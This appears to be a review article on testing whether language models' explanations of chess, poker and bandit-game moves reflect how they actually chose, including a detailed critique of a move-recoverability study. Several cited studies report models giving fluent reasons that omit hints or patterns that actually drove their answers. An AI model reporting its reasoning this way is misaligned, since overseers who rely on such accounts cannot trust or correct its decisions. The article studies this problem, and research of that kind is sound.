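# Using chess, Go and other games to test whether AI models' stated reasons match their play

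## What a game can check about an explanation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play board games. A user can type in a chess position, get a move, and ask the model to explain it. The model usually answers confidently, but its stated reason may have nothing to do with how it chose the move. Researchers use chess, Go and similar games to study this gap because software can check facts about a game that have no equivalent in most prose, such as where the pieces stand, which moves the rules allow, and how good the chosen move was.

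This worry predates chess-playing chatbots. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing how convincing an explanation is with how accurately it reflects what the system did. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that misstates how the model reached that prediction.

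The problem became more pressing once models began to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text reads like a transcript of thinking, but its scientific interpretation was still unsettled in July 2026, as John Pavlus wrote in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues, had shown that it can be misleading. They gave models worked multiple-choice examples, with the options reordered so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter on a new question too, and wrote arguments for it that never mentioned the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Anthropic, the developer of Claude,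 later ran a similar test on newer models by slipping a hint about the answer into the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

A *faithful* explanation describes the process that produced the model's choice. A *plausible* explanation sounds right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In a game, a *correct* explanation consists of true claims about the position that support the move.

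An explanation can be faithful, plausible or correct without having the other two properties. If a program always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order and reports that rule, its explanation is faithful, but no chess player would find it plausible, and it gives the move no support. A model might give away its queen out of a habit learned from its training games, then explain fluently that the move helps control the centre. If the move does nothing for the centre, that explanation is only plausible. A model that remembers the solution to an endgame puzzle might justify it with a winning line of forty sound moves. That explanation is correct, but few readers could follow it, and the model calculated none of it before choosing its move.

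Explanations are hard to judge when they are plausible and correct but unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found a mixture of addition features and something like a lookup table for sums of numbers "near 36" and "near 60". When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. A teacher would accept that account because the method is valid and gives the right sum, but it leaves out the lookup table.

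For games, it is much better to judge an explanation's faithfulness separately from its correctness. A model that plays a bad move for a bad reason, and reports that reason, has given a faithful explanation. Barez and colleagues counted procedural correctness as part of faithfulness in an earlier version of their paper. The 2026 version is looser. It lists four conditions: each step matters to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the reasoning, the text leaves out no critical cause, and the reasoning is sound. It says soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason wrongly, but it later calls all four conditions jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with that.

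Jacovi and Goldberg drew two rules from their distinction between faithfulness and plausibility that apply directly to chess. The first is that people should not judge faithfulness by reading explanations, since their judgement measures plausibility; if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. The second is that researchers should not judge faithfulness against "gold labels", the answers that experts consider right, since these show what the model should have done. In chess, a grandmaster's comment on a position and a chess program's best move are both gold labels. A close match with either is evidence that an explanation is correct, but at most indirect evidence that it is faithful.

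They also asked for a graded scale instead of a yes-or-no verdict, arguing that any explanation simplifies the process behind it and so misses something.

### Did the text describe the choice, or cause it?

Researchers use the word "faithful" in two ways. It can mean that a model's explanation describes the process behind its choice, or that the model wrote the explanation first and chose as it did because of what it had written.

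In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning causes its answer. They had a model with 175 billion parameters write out reasoning for questions from eight multiple-choice tests. Then they cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer, or planted a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the written reasoning probably did not produce it. On three sets of school-level science questions, the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time, while on algebra word problems it did so more than 60% of the time. In a separate experiment with sums, the written reasoning affected the answer less when the sum was easier and when the model was larger.

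A reason that a model writes after moving cannot have caused the move, but it might still accurately describe how the move came about. Conversely, written reasoning can influence a choice and still leave out what mattered. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that a hint the model never mentions can affect the answer partly through the written reasoning. They object to calling such reasoning unfaithful merely because it omits the hint, since any short account of a large computation leaves things out. In their view, many supposedly unfaithful explanations are only incomplete. One of their results supports this. When they told models that a Stanford professor favoured an answer and sampled the reasoning 16 times, one of the three models tested mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases. But incompleteness leaves many omissions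 unexplained, because the other two models stayed below 50%, and extra samples hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or a visual mark.

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) called the two readings *contextual* and *parametric* faithfulness. Contextual faithfulness means that the answer depends on the text in the model's context. Parametric faithfulness means that the text matches the reasoning stored in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. To test parametric faithfulness, they altered the parameters to erase the information in one reasoning step, then asked for the answer again without any written reasoning. They counted the step as faithful if the answer changed and the model's other abilities remained intact.

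None of these tests measures the process itself directly, and their results do not agree very well. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to score better on one contextual test and checked whether their scores on other contextual tests also rose. They did in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another, so the tests overlap somewhat but are far from measuring a single property. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that write long reasoning, separates two requirements, that the output be consistent from reasoning to answer and that the reasoning influenced the answer, because a perfectly consistent text can still fail the second.

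If a model moves first in a game and explains afterwards, only the descriptive reading makes sense, but if it writes a chain of thought before moving, both readings do. Difficulty also matters. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) planted flawed steps in a small model's reasoning about whether requests were safe. The effects inside the model were brief in easy cases and lasting in hard ones. Checkmate in one move is an easy case for a strong model, so its written reasoning there may not affect the move.

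### Notation, engines and training

A few tools of the trade recur in nearly every study. FEN is a one-line text code for a chess position. Here is the one that the rest of this section uses:

`6k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/5PPP/3R2K1 w - - 0 1`

The part before the first space describes the board row by row, starting from Black's side. Digits count empty squares, capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's. So `6k1` means six empty squares, the black king and one empty square. Black has a king on g8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White has a rook on d1, a king on g1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. The `w` means White is to move. The two dashes rule out castling and the special pawn capture called *en passant*, and the last two numbers are move counters.

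Players write a rook's move from d1 to d8 as Rd8, or as Rd8# if it gives checkmate. Chess software usually writes it as d1d8, the starting square followed by the destination. Chess programmers call this UCI notation, after the protocol that uses it.

An engine is a program that evaluates positions and finds moves far better than people can. Stockfish is the standard engine for chess, and KataGo is a leading one for Go. Chess engines traditionally give their evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *Centipawn loss* is the engine's evaluation after the best move minus its evaluation after the move actually played, both from the mover's side. A loss of 0 means that the player chose the engine's best move or one with an equal evaluation.

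The unit is less solid than it looks. Seminar notes from the University at Buffalo point out that centipawn figures belong to a particular engine, and that a programmer can rescale them freely so long as the ranking of moves stays the same. Stockfish's developers now define an advantage of one pawn as a 50% chance of winning, estimated from games that the engine plays against itself. The chess site Lichess uses a curve fitted to real games instead:

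Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

On this curve, a move that takes a player from +100 to −100 centipawns lowers their winning chances by about 18 percentage points, while a move from +1000 to +800 lowers them by about 2.5, even though both lose 200 centipawns. Forced mates are a further problem because "mate in one" has no centipawn value, so researchers have to pick a large number to stand for it. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) attributes some of its enormous raw losses to this conversion and prefers clipped values.

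Go engines more often report a win rate, the estimated chance that a player wins from the position. This is more complicated in chess, where draws are common. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that the engine AlphaZero counted a draw as half a win, so its "probability of winning" was really an expected score.

Two training methods also come up repeatedly, and neither guarantees faithful explanations. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on examples of the output they want, such as positions paired with strong moves or with human commentary. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. In chess, the score usually comes from an engine. A model trained on human commentary learns to write as commentators do, and a reward based only on the move does not constrain the accompanying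 text, as long as the text doesn't make the move worse.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one fact, such as which piece stands on d8, from the numbers a model computes while processing text (its activations). A successful probe shows that the activations contain the fact, but not that the model used it.

### Four checks on one position

In the position above, Rd8 is checkmate. The rook attacks along the back row, so the king can't escape to f8 or h8, and Black's own pawns occupy the other three squares next to the king. Black can't capture the rook or block the check. Players call this a back-rank mate, and it is common in beginners' books.

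Software can check four things about a model that plays Rd8 and explains it.

1. **Claims about the board.** A short program can read the FEN and confirm or refute "Black has a queen" or "there are no pawns on the d-file". It cannot do much with "White has the initiative".
2. **Legality.** White has exactly 20 legal moves here, and Rd8 is among them.
3. **Move quality.** An engine ranks Rd8 above the other 19, because it ends the game.
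4. **Agreement between text and move.** The text should name the move that the model played, or at least give a reason that fits it better than it fits the alternatives. One way to measure this is to delete every mention of the move and see whether a second model can still infer it.

What software cannot check directly is the reason that the model used. Three possible explanations of Rd8 show the difference.

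| Explanation | True of the board? | Singles out Rd8? | Establishes why the model played it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It wins the queen" | No, Black has no queen | No | No |
| "The rook uses the open file" | Yes | No | No |
| "The king is trapped behind its own pawns" | Yes | Yes, if the aim is immediate mate | No |

A check of the board shows that "It wins the queen" is false, but the explanation may still be faithful. If the model's internal representation of the board wrongly included a black queen on d8, the model may have played Rd8 to capture her, and the explanation would faithfully report that mistaken reason. The false sentence alone is not evidence either way, though a probe could provide some.

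"The rook uses the open file" is true, since no pawn stands on the d-file, but it is nearly useless as an explanation because only one of White's 12 rook moves, Rf1, clearly contradicts it. Six other moves also take the rook up the d-file, and four more shift it to a different open file.

A chess teacher would want the trapped-king explanation. By itself it does not single out Rd8, because Re1 also exploits the trapped king by preparing mate on e8, though Black then has time to make an escape square. If the explanation is read as a reason for immediate mate, it fits only Rd8, since none of the other 19 moves gives check.

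Even so, several different processes could lead to the same move and the same sentence. The model might have worked through the king's escape squares, or recalled the position or a very similar one from a book in its training data. It might simply tend to give check whenever it can. In each case, it would be likely to write "the king is trapped behind its own pawns", because that is what people write about back-rank mates.

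Small changes to the position help to separate the candidates. If Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7, Rd8 is still check, but the king can escape to h7. A model that still says the king is trapped is reciting its earlier explanation. If the pawns stay where they were and Black has an extra knight on c6, the king is just as trapped, but Rd8 loses the rook to the knight. A model that gives check out of habit, or that looks only at the pawns, would still play Rd8. This second change also shows that the original explanation was incomplete, because the move worked only when the king had no escape and Black could not take the rook.

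Handling all three positions well rules out the crudest accounts of a model's play. The model could still have recalled a richer set of patterns, even if its text describes calculation. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own work, since they could not know whether their list of hypotheses was complete without separate access to the model's real reasoning.

### Why chess, and where it stops

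Chess suits this kind of test because, as Parfenova explains, the whole position is visible, the legal moves form a finite list, and an engine can judge a move without reading the explanation. Researchers can also produce unlimited new positions, including near-copies like the ones above in which one pawn or knight changes the right answer. People have written about chess for centuries, so models have plenty of human explanation to learn from, but this also makes plausible chess prose very easy to produce.

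One limit is that engines evaluate positions without giving reasons. Stockfish outputs an evaluation and the move it rates highest, and websites add labels such as "blunder" afterwards. Stockfish's evaluation comes from searching a vast number of continuations, so it includes no verbal explanation, such as "the king is trapped", to compare with the model's. The evaluation can also be wrong, because Stockfish skips so many unpromising lines that it sometimes misses a short forced mate that a slower, exhaustive search would find.

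The other limit is that a good move can have several sound reasons. A knight move might defend a pawn, attack a bishop and clear a line for the rook, and a strong player might have chosen it for any one of these reasons. If a model mentions the pawn and the annotator mentions the bishop, neither is wrong. Tests that look inside the model have the same problem. Tutek and colleagues note that when erasing a reasoning step leaves the answer unchanged, the model's explanation may be unfaithful, or the model may have had another valid route to the answer. They therefore treat their measured rate of faithful explanations as a lower bound.

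## Can the move be recovered from the explanation?

A specific reason for a chess move should help a reader work out which move it was. In the back-rank position above, a player who hears only "the king is trapped behind its own pawns" can find Rd8. In September 2026, Parfenova turned this idea into a test by deleting the move from a model's explanation and asking a second model to guess what the first one played.

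The approach comes from research on ordinary text. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, judged an explanation by how well it helped an observer predict a model's answer. They warned that the observer can succeed without learning anything from the reason, either because the question makes the answer obvious or because the explanation contains it. Human explanations usually do contain it. In the two collections that they studied, an observer model could predict the answer from the human explanation alone about 85% and 97% of the time. Their score therefore subtracts what the observer could guess anyway, and keeps explanations that leak the answer apart from those that don't:

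gain = success with question and explanation − success with question alone

score = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations)

In chess, the explanation leaks the move mostly through notation, which a program can delete. The subtraction is still necessary, and how to interpret Parfenova's results depends largely on where it can be done.

### How the test works

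Parfenova took 200 endgame puzzles (positions with few pieces left) with difficulty ratings between 500 and 2000 from the Lichess database. Each puzzle has a FEN (a text encoding of the position) and a solution, called the *reference move*. The procedure has four steps.

1. A model receives the FEN and returns a move, the *generated move*, with an explanation. Parfenova used three prompt styles, asking for a brief explanation, a calculation or a lesson, so each puzzle produces three explanations.
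2. A program masks the explanation by deleting the move and the most direct references to it.
3. A second model, the decoder, receives the FEN and the masked text and guesses the move in UCI notation. It can offer several guesses in order of preference.
4. The program compares the guesses with the generated move and, separately, with the reference move.

The result is the *move recoverability*:

Recoverability = number of correctly inferred moves / number of explanations

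Parfenova ran the first step on six models: GPT-4.1-mini, Kimi-K2-Instruct, Qwen3-32B and three versions of Llama. GPT-4.1-mini and Kimi-K2 played legal moves about half the time, while the other four did so less than 7% of the time. The results on recovering moves all use explanations by GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

How much text to delete is a matter of judgement. Strict masking removes move notation and direct mentions of the move, but leaves words such as "promotion" (a pawn reaching the last row and becoming a stronger piece). Parfenova ran an automatic detector over 60 strictly masked explanations and still found promotion vocabulary in 56.7% of them. If only one pawn is a step from the last row, that word reveals the move. Maximal masking also removes coordinates, phrases that tie a piece to a square, promotion terms and phrases that announce a move. The detector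 found nothing after maximal masking. But promotion may be the actual reason for a pawn move, and maximal masking would then delete that reason.

Recoverability measures how specific an explanation is, which is only loosely related to how faithful it is. An explanation that a model makes up afterwards gets a perfect score if it fits only the move played, while an accurate report such as "I have seen this position before" would score zero. Parfenova therefore calls the measure a behavioural proxy for faithfulness and does not claim that it reveals the process behind the move.

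### GPT-4.1-mini guessing its own moves

When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, its first guess matched the generated move for 39.8% of brief explanations, 37.9% of calculations and 39.1% of lessons. Counting its top three guesses raised the match rates to between 46% and 52%. The calculations averaged 146 words, compared with 44 for the brief explanations, and named more squares and moves, but they were no easier to decode.

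The decoder's first guess matched the reference move much less often, in 5.8%, 5.6% and 9.1% of cases. Parfenova concludes that the explanations communicate the model's own move considerably better than the correct one. That is true, but GPT-4.1-mini's poor play made this result almost inevitable. The model solved between 7% and 9.5% of the puzzles, depending on the prompt, so even a decoder that always recovered the generated move would match the reference move only that often.

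The 38–40% recovery rate is more interesting but much harder to interpret, because other decoders scored far lower. On the same masked explanations, Llama-3.3-70B recovered the generated move in 6.7% to 7.7% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 5.7% to 9.7%. GPT-4.1-mini may be better at inferring moves from explanations, but it was also guessing its own moves, and a model given the same position twice may choose the same move regardless of the accompanying text.

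A board-only baseline would separate these possibilities. If GPT-4.1-mini, shown only the FEN, repeated its earlier move 10% of the time, the masked explanation would add almost 30 percentage points; at 35%, it would add very little. Parfenova ran board-only controls for Llama and Qwen but not for GPT-4.1-mini, so the 38–40% isn't evidence that the explanations carry information. In her data, GPT-4.1-mini chose a move in each position three times, once per prompt style, so how often those moves agree would give a rough estimate of the baseline.

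Illegal moves may give the self-decoder another advantage. Between 41% and 59% of GPT-4.1-mini's moves were legal, depending on the prompt. A decoder that chooses only legal moves can never recover the rest, however clear the explanation. But if GPT-4.1-mini misreads the FEN and puts a rook on the wrong square when choosing a move, it may make the same mistake when decoding and arrive at the same illegal move.

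Llama and Qwen have the opposite problem. When Parfenova had them solve the puzzles themselves, both found the reference move less than 1% of the time, although Qwen failed mostly because it returned no readable move. Getting from "the king is trapped" to a particular rook move requires some skill at chess, and a decoder without that skill will fail on good explanations as well as bad ones. Parfenova points out that both decoders did well on unmasked text and so understood the task, but unmasked text includes the move, so they only had to copy it.

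### Four extra moves

For the controls, Parfenova used 50 of the puzzles and gave Llama and Qwen different combinations of board and text. These are the shares of generated moves that each decoder recovered with its first guess:

| What the decoder saw | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Board and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
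| Board and strictly masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and maximally masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Fifty puzzles in three prompt styles gave 150 explanations. Llama recovered 7 moves from the board alone, 11 with the strictly masked explanation and 102 with the unmasked one. The masked text therefore provided about 4% of the full text's benefit (4 extra moves compared with 95). Parfenova's confidence intervals for the gain from masked text include zero with both decoders.

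These figures count an unreadable answer as a failure, and unreadable answers were common. Llama gave a usable move in 51% of board-only trials, 44% of strictly masked trials and 88% of unmasked trials. Among usable answers, it recovered 9.2% of moves from the board (7 of 76) and 16.9% with the masked text (11 of 65). The higher rate with masked text could easily be chance, and the usable answers come from different positions in each condition. On the full set of 200 puzzles, where almost all of Llama's answers were readable, it still recovered only 7–8% of moves from masked text.

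Results can depend heavily on how a program reads a model's answer. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compared the decisions that models stated in a poker simulator with the actions they took. A program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 22–26% of cases. When the models had to put the decision on a labelled line, the mismatch rate fell below 2%.

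One control result is more favourable to the explanations. Llama never guessed the reference move from the board alone, but did so eight times with the strictly masked text. If those guesses also matched GPT-4.1-mini's move, then GPT-4.1-mini had solved those puzzles, so up to eight of the eleven recovered moves may have been correct. At its usual rate, GPT-4.1-mini would have solved only about 12 of the 150 cases. The masked explanations may therefore have been quite informative when the move was correct and nearly useless otherwise. The numbers are tiny, and the published tables don't show how many guesses matched both moves, but this would be easy to check.

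The decoders may also have needed to reason before answering. Parfenova ran Qwen without visible reasoning. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening part of another model's solution to competition mathematics problems. When models had to answer at once, 94.5% of first successes came only after the answer had appeared in the text. When models could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before it appeared. A chess decoder that could reason first might similarly recover more moves from a masked explanation. It would also find more moves from the board alone, so its results would have to be compared with a higher baseline.

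### Scoring every legal move

An explanation might make a move more likely without making it the decoder's first choice, and the decoder's guess alone would not show this. Parfenova therefore also measured how much probability a model gives to each candidate move.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of words or notation, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole move is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each one conditional on the tokens before it. Researchers usually add logarithms instead, which gives the same ranking:

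score(move) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

Suppose a model splits the rook move d1d8 into d1 and d8 and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The move's probability is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and its score, the natural log of that probability, is −1.61. If the two parts of the king move g1f1 get 0.2 and 0.5, its probability is 0.10 and its score is −2.30, so it ranks below the rook move. This ranking doesn't require a decoder to produce a readable answer, and even a small change in preference can affect it.

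Without any explanation, the open models that Parfenova scored had only a mild preference for the correct moves. Qwen2.5-32B chose from a shortlist of candidates on all 200 puzzles. It ranked the reference move first in 24.5% of cases and in its top three in 55.5%. Llama-3.1-70B did slightly better, at 28.5% and 57.5%. These preferences also did little to predict which explanations were easy to decode. When Parfenova sorted the puzzles by how highly a smaller model, Mistral-7B, ranked the reference move, recoverability showed no clear trend. It was 35% where the move ranked first, 41% where it ranked fourth or fifth, and 30% where it ranked lower.

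Scores of this kind can mislead because different wordings of one answer compete for probability, as Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition*. A model can favour "computer" and still give it a low score because some of the probability went to "PC". Similarly, a chess model may put probability on Rd8 when the scorer counts only d1d8. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this can't change which choice wins if the probability on all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two choices.

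Parfenova's scores are probably far from meeting it. In a side analysis of 20 puzzles, Qwen2.5-32B gave the reference move an average log-probability of −17.64, or about one chance in 46 million. On the 200 puzzles, the reference move's log-probability was only about 2 below the top candidate's. If the two sets are alike, the model would almost never write even the top candidate. The problem is less serious when researchers compare the same moves with and without an explanation, as Parfenova did next.

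### An explanation from the wrong puzzle

Qwen2.5-32B scored every legal move in 50 puzzles. Its input was either the board alone or the board with one of three texts: GPT-4.1-mini's maximally masked explanation, the unmasked explanation, or an explanation GPT-4.1-mini wrote for a different puzzle. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the reference move ranked in the top three.

| What the scorer saw | Brief | Calculation | Lesson |
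|---|---|---|---|
| Board only | 42% | 40% | 36% |
| Board and masked explanation | 36% | 42% | 36% |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| Board and an explanation from another puzzle | 26% | 22% | 30% |

The real explanations did not reliably change the correct move's rank, but they did raise the generated move's rank. With unmasked text, the generated move ranked first in 50%, 40% and 60% of puzzles, up from 8–10% with the board alone. Those rates are probably close to the maximum, because the ranking included only legal moves and roughly half of GPT-4.1-mini's moves were illegal. Masked text had a much weaker effect, putting the generated move in the top three in four, two and six more puzzles out of 50. Small differences deserve little weight, since even the board-only row, where the scorer saw no explanation, varies by three puzzles between columns.

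The explanations from other puzzles had a larger effect, and it was harmful. The reference move dropped out of the top three in a net 16% of puzzles with brief explanations (95% interval 4% to 30%), 18% with calculations (6% to 30%) and only 6% with lessons. Parfenova takes this as a sign that fluent but irrelevant chess reasoning steers the model towards an interpretation that doesn't fit the board.

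The result may have a more mundane explanation. The paper describes masking for the genuine explanations but not for the borrowed ones. If the borrowed text still contained moves, Qwen may have favoured legal moves that used the same squares. Any paragraph placed between the board and the answer might also worsen Qwen's answers, and Parfenova had no neutral text for comparison.

Two other studies make the steering interpretation more believable. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that the more closely irrelevant passages resemble the question, the more they lower reasoning models' accuracy, and a chess explanation for the wrong position resembles the question very closely. Okcu, Wang and colleagues got a stronger effect by transplanting reasoning within one model in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026). Their model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach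 a goal on a small grid. They gave it one situation together with the beginning of its own reasoning from another, then made it choose a direction immediately. On average, it put 60–67% of its probability on the action that belonged to the transplanted reasoning and 13–17% on the action it had originally chosen for the situation it was given.

Okcu and colleagues found that adding one sentence recommending the model's second choice always switched its preference when the model was less than 70% confident in its eventual action, and did so in 62.5% of cases when it was at least 95% confident. A neutral sentence, added as a control, changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases.

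So reasoning text can change what a model does next, even when the model didn't write it. But in the chess experiment, Qwen2.5-32B read explanations written by GPT-4.1-mini. Qwen's preferences show how one model's text affects another model, but they don't show whether GPT-4.1-mini's own reasons influenced its moves.

### Chess vocabulary and correct moves

Strong players think partly in named patterns, or motifs. One is the *opposition*, in which two kings face each other with one square between them and the player who has to move is at a disadvantage. Parfenova listed the motifs expected in each type of endgame and checked whether the explanations mentioned them. For pawn endgames, the list covered promotion, passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), the opposition and king activity.

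In the 40 pawn endings, 93 of the 120 explanations mentioned an expected motif. The decoder, GPT-4.1-mini, recovered the move from 54.8% of these and from 25.9% of the other 27. Accuracy hardly differed, at 14.0% with a motif and 11.1% without. In rook endings, the decoder recovered the move from 52.0% of explanations with a motif and 40.0% of those without, but accuracy was lower with a motif (9.2%) than without (14.3%).

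The data only weakly support the conclusion that naming a motif makes the model's intention clearer without improving its chess. The group of pawn-ending explanations without a motif contains only three correct moves, so the comparison couldn't detect a moderate difference in accuracy. "Promotion" is also both a motif and a word that survives strict masking, so some of the gain in recoverability may be leakage. In a simple position with one advanced pawn, a model is likely to write about promotion and also likely to push the same pawn when acting as the decoder. When Parfenova adjusted for prompt style, material, puzzle rating and other factors, the link between motifs and recoverability was small, and its confidence interval included zero.

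Endings with both queens and rooks provide the better evidence against relying on vocabulary. Almost every explanation (97.9%) mentioned an expected motif, but the moves were correct in only 3.7% of cases. The check only matched words, so an explanation counted as mentioning the opposition even if the kings stood on opposite sides of the board.

A small pilot with positions from an endgame book shows that an explanation can give a motif that fits the right move and still misjudge the position. In one position White can only draw, but the model chose the book's move, a pawn advance to h4, and explained that it "initiates a winning plan for White". A score for correct moves would give this answer full marks, and a decoder that checks for a pawn move probably would too.

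Parfenova also recorded people talking through pawn endings from the same book. Before they saw the solution, they tried out moves, had doubts and changed their minds. Once they knew the book's line, they spoke less than half as much but more specifically. Their average score rose from 0.30 to 0.61 on a scale that rewards named squares, moves and concrete lines. With only three transcripts, these numbers are illustrative at best. But people, too, give neater reasons once they know the answer, and a model that explains a move it has already chosen is in the same position.

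### Shifting one piece

If an explanation depends on the position, it should change when the position changes. Parfenova shifted a king or a pawn in 25 puzzles, kept the positions legal and gave them to Mistral-7B. The generated move changed in 96% of the altered positions, and the move with the highest probability changed in all of them. The explanations also changed, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.20, where 1 means identical text, although some stock phrases remained. The decoder's guess changed in 82% of cases.

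These numbers show that Mistral-7B was not reciting a fixed answer, but they do not show whether it noticed what the shift had changed. UCI notation includes the starting square, so shifting the king from e5 to e6 renames every king move even if the plan is the same. A model that picked moves almost at random would change its answer just as often, and Parfenova does not compare the results with asking about the same position twice. Parfenova also did not choose the shifts according to whether they kept or overturned the solution.

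Recoverability could not show any effect in this test because the decoder's guesses were almost always wrong to begin with. No guess changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Targeted changes to the position would be more informative. With Black's pawn on h6 in the back-rank position, the king is no longer trapped, so the trapped-king explanation should disappear. Moving White's pawn from h2 to h3 leaves the mate intact, so the explanation should stay. Using both changes means that a model could not pass the test by changing its answer every time.

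### What a rerun would need

Nobody appears to have published results from the masking test on the stronger models of 2026. The closest work, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), compares a specially trained chess model with GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It grades the recommended moves, the supporting variations and the coherence of the prose, so it measures correctness or plausibility. Studies in other domains disagree on whether a model's explanations help an observer predict its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they helped for every model it evaluated, while *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit from the explanations of models without special training.

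Using a model that usually plays legal and sensible moves would remove several of the difficulties above. GPT-4.1-mini's legal moves had a median loss of about 460 centipawns, nearly five pawns, so most of its explanations were for serious mistakes. With about 16 correct moves per 200 puzzles, Parfenova could hardly test whether good moves come with more informative reasons, but a stronger model would make that test possible.

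The Lichess puzzle file gives each position before the opponent's move, which is listed first and is usually a mistake. Researchers have to play that move on the board before asking for a solution, or the opponent's move will be treated as the correct answer. The paper says only that each puzzle provides a FEN and a reference solution.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids that problem by using 100 positions that Epoch AI, a research group, generated with Stockfish. The positions appear in no other source, so a model can't have memorised their solutions. They are challenging even for experienced players; of five who each tried 20, the best two solved 75%. Each position has a single best move, so answers are easy to score.

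For testing recoverability, however, a single best move is a drawback if the models are strong. A good decoder will find that move from the board alone, as it would find Rd8 in the back-rank position, so the explanation can't improve its guess. Positions with several moves that an engine rates about equally would work better. The decoder couldn't use chess skill alone to work out which of them the model played, so any gain over the board-only baseline would have to come from the explanation. The decoder should be a different model from the one that wrote the explanation, and at least as good at chess.

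## When the stated calculation and the chosen action differ

A chess explanation rarely implies exactly one move, so Parfenova needed a second model to guess the move from the text. In simpler games, a model can write out a complete decision rule and the numbers that go into it, and a program can compute which action follows. If the model then takes a different action, the calculation it wrote down did not determine its choice. Researchers call this mismatch the *knowing-doing gap*.

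*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for language models playing NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game. The models often left the dungeon shortly after starting, which ends the game at once, but they described this consequence correctly when asked in a separate conversation. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it could explain that rotten food was dangerous. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo et al., 2024) applies the term to chess, where models with detailed knowledge of the game almost always lost to the weakest setting of Stockfish.

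Neither study compares an explanation with the action it was meant to explain, because each tested knowledge and play in separate conversations. A model that can state that rotten food kills may fail to produce that fact while playing. A stricter test would require the calculation and the action in the same response.

### A button-pressing game with a known rule

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with a multi-armed bandit. The model has a row of coloured buttons and 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the model doesn't know. If the model keeps pressing the best button so far, it may miss a better one, but trying another button uses up a press.

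The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule is a standard way to balance the two. It gives each button a value and presses the button with the highest:

UCB = average reward so far + √(2 × ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, so it is large for buttons the player has hardly tried. An untried button has n = 0 and counts as infinitely valuable, so a player following the rule tries every button once before comparing them.

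Suppose a player has made ten presses on three buttons:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| Blue | 3 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Green | 1 | 0.20 | 2.15 | 2.35 |

Red has paid best, but the rule picks green, because a single press reveals little about green's true average.

Schmied and colleagues gave this task to Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, in 64 games of 50 presses each, for a total of 3,200 decisions. They scored each response as follows.

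1. The prompt told the model to write down the UCB rule, compute a value for every button, and act on those values.
2. The researchers extracted the values from the reasoning text and recomputed the true values from the same history of presses and rewards.
3. They counted the reasoning as correct if the extracted and true values put the same button first. The numbers themselves did not have to match, because the model struggled with logarithms and square roots.
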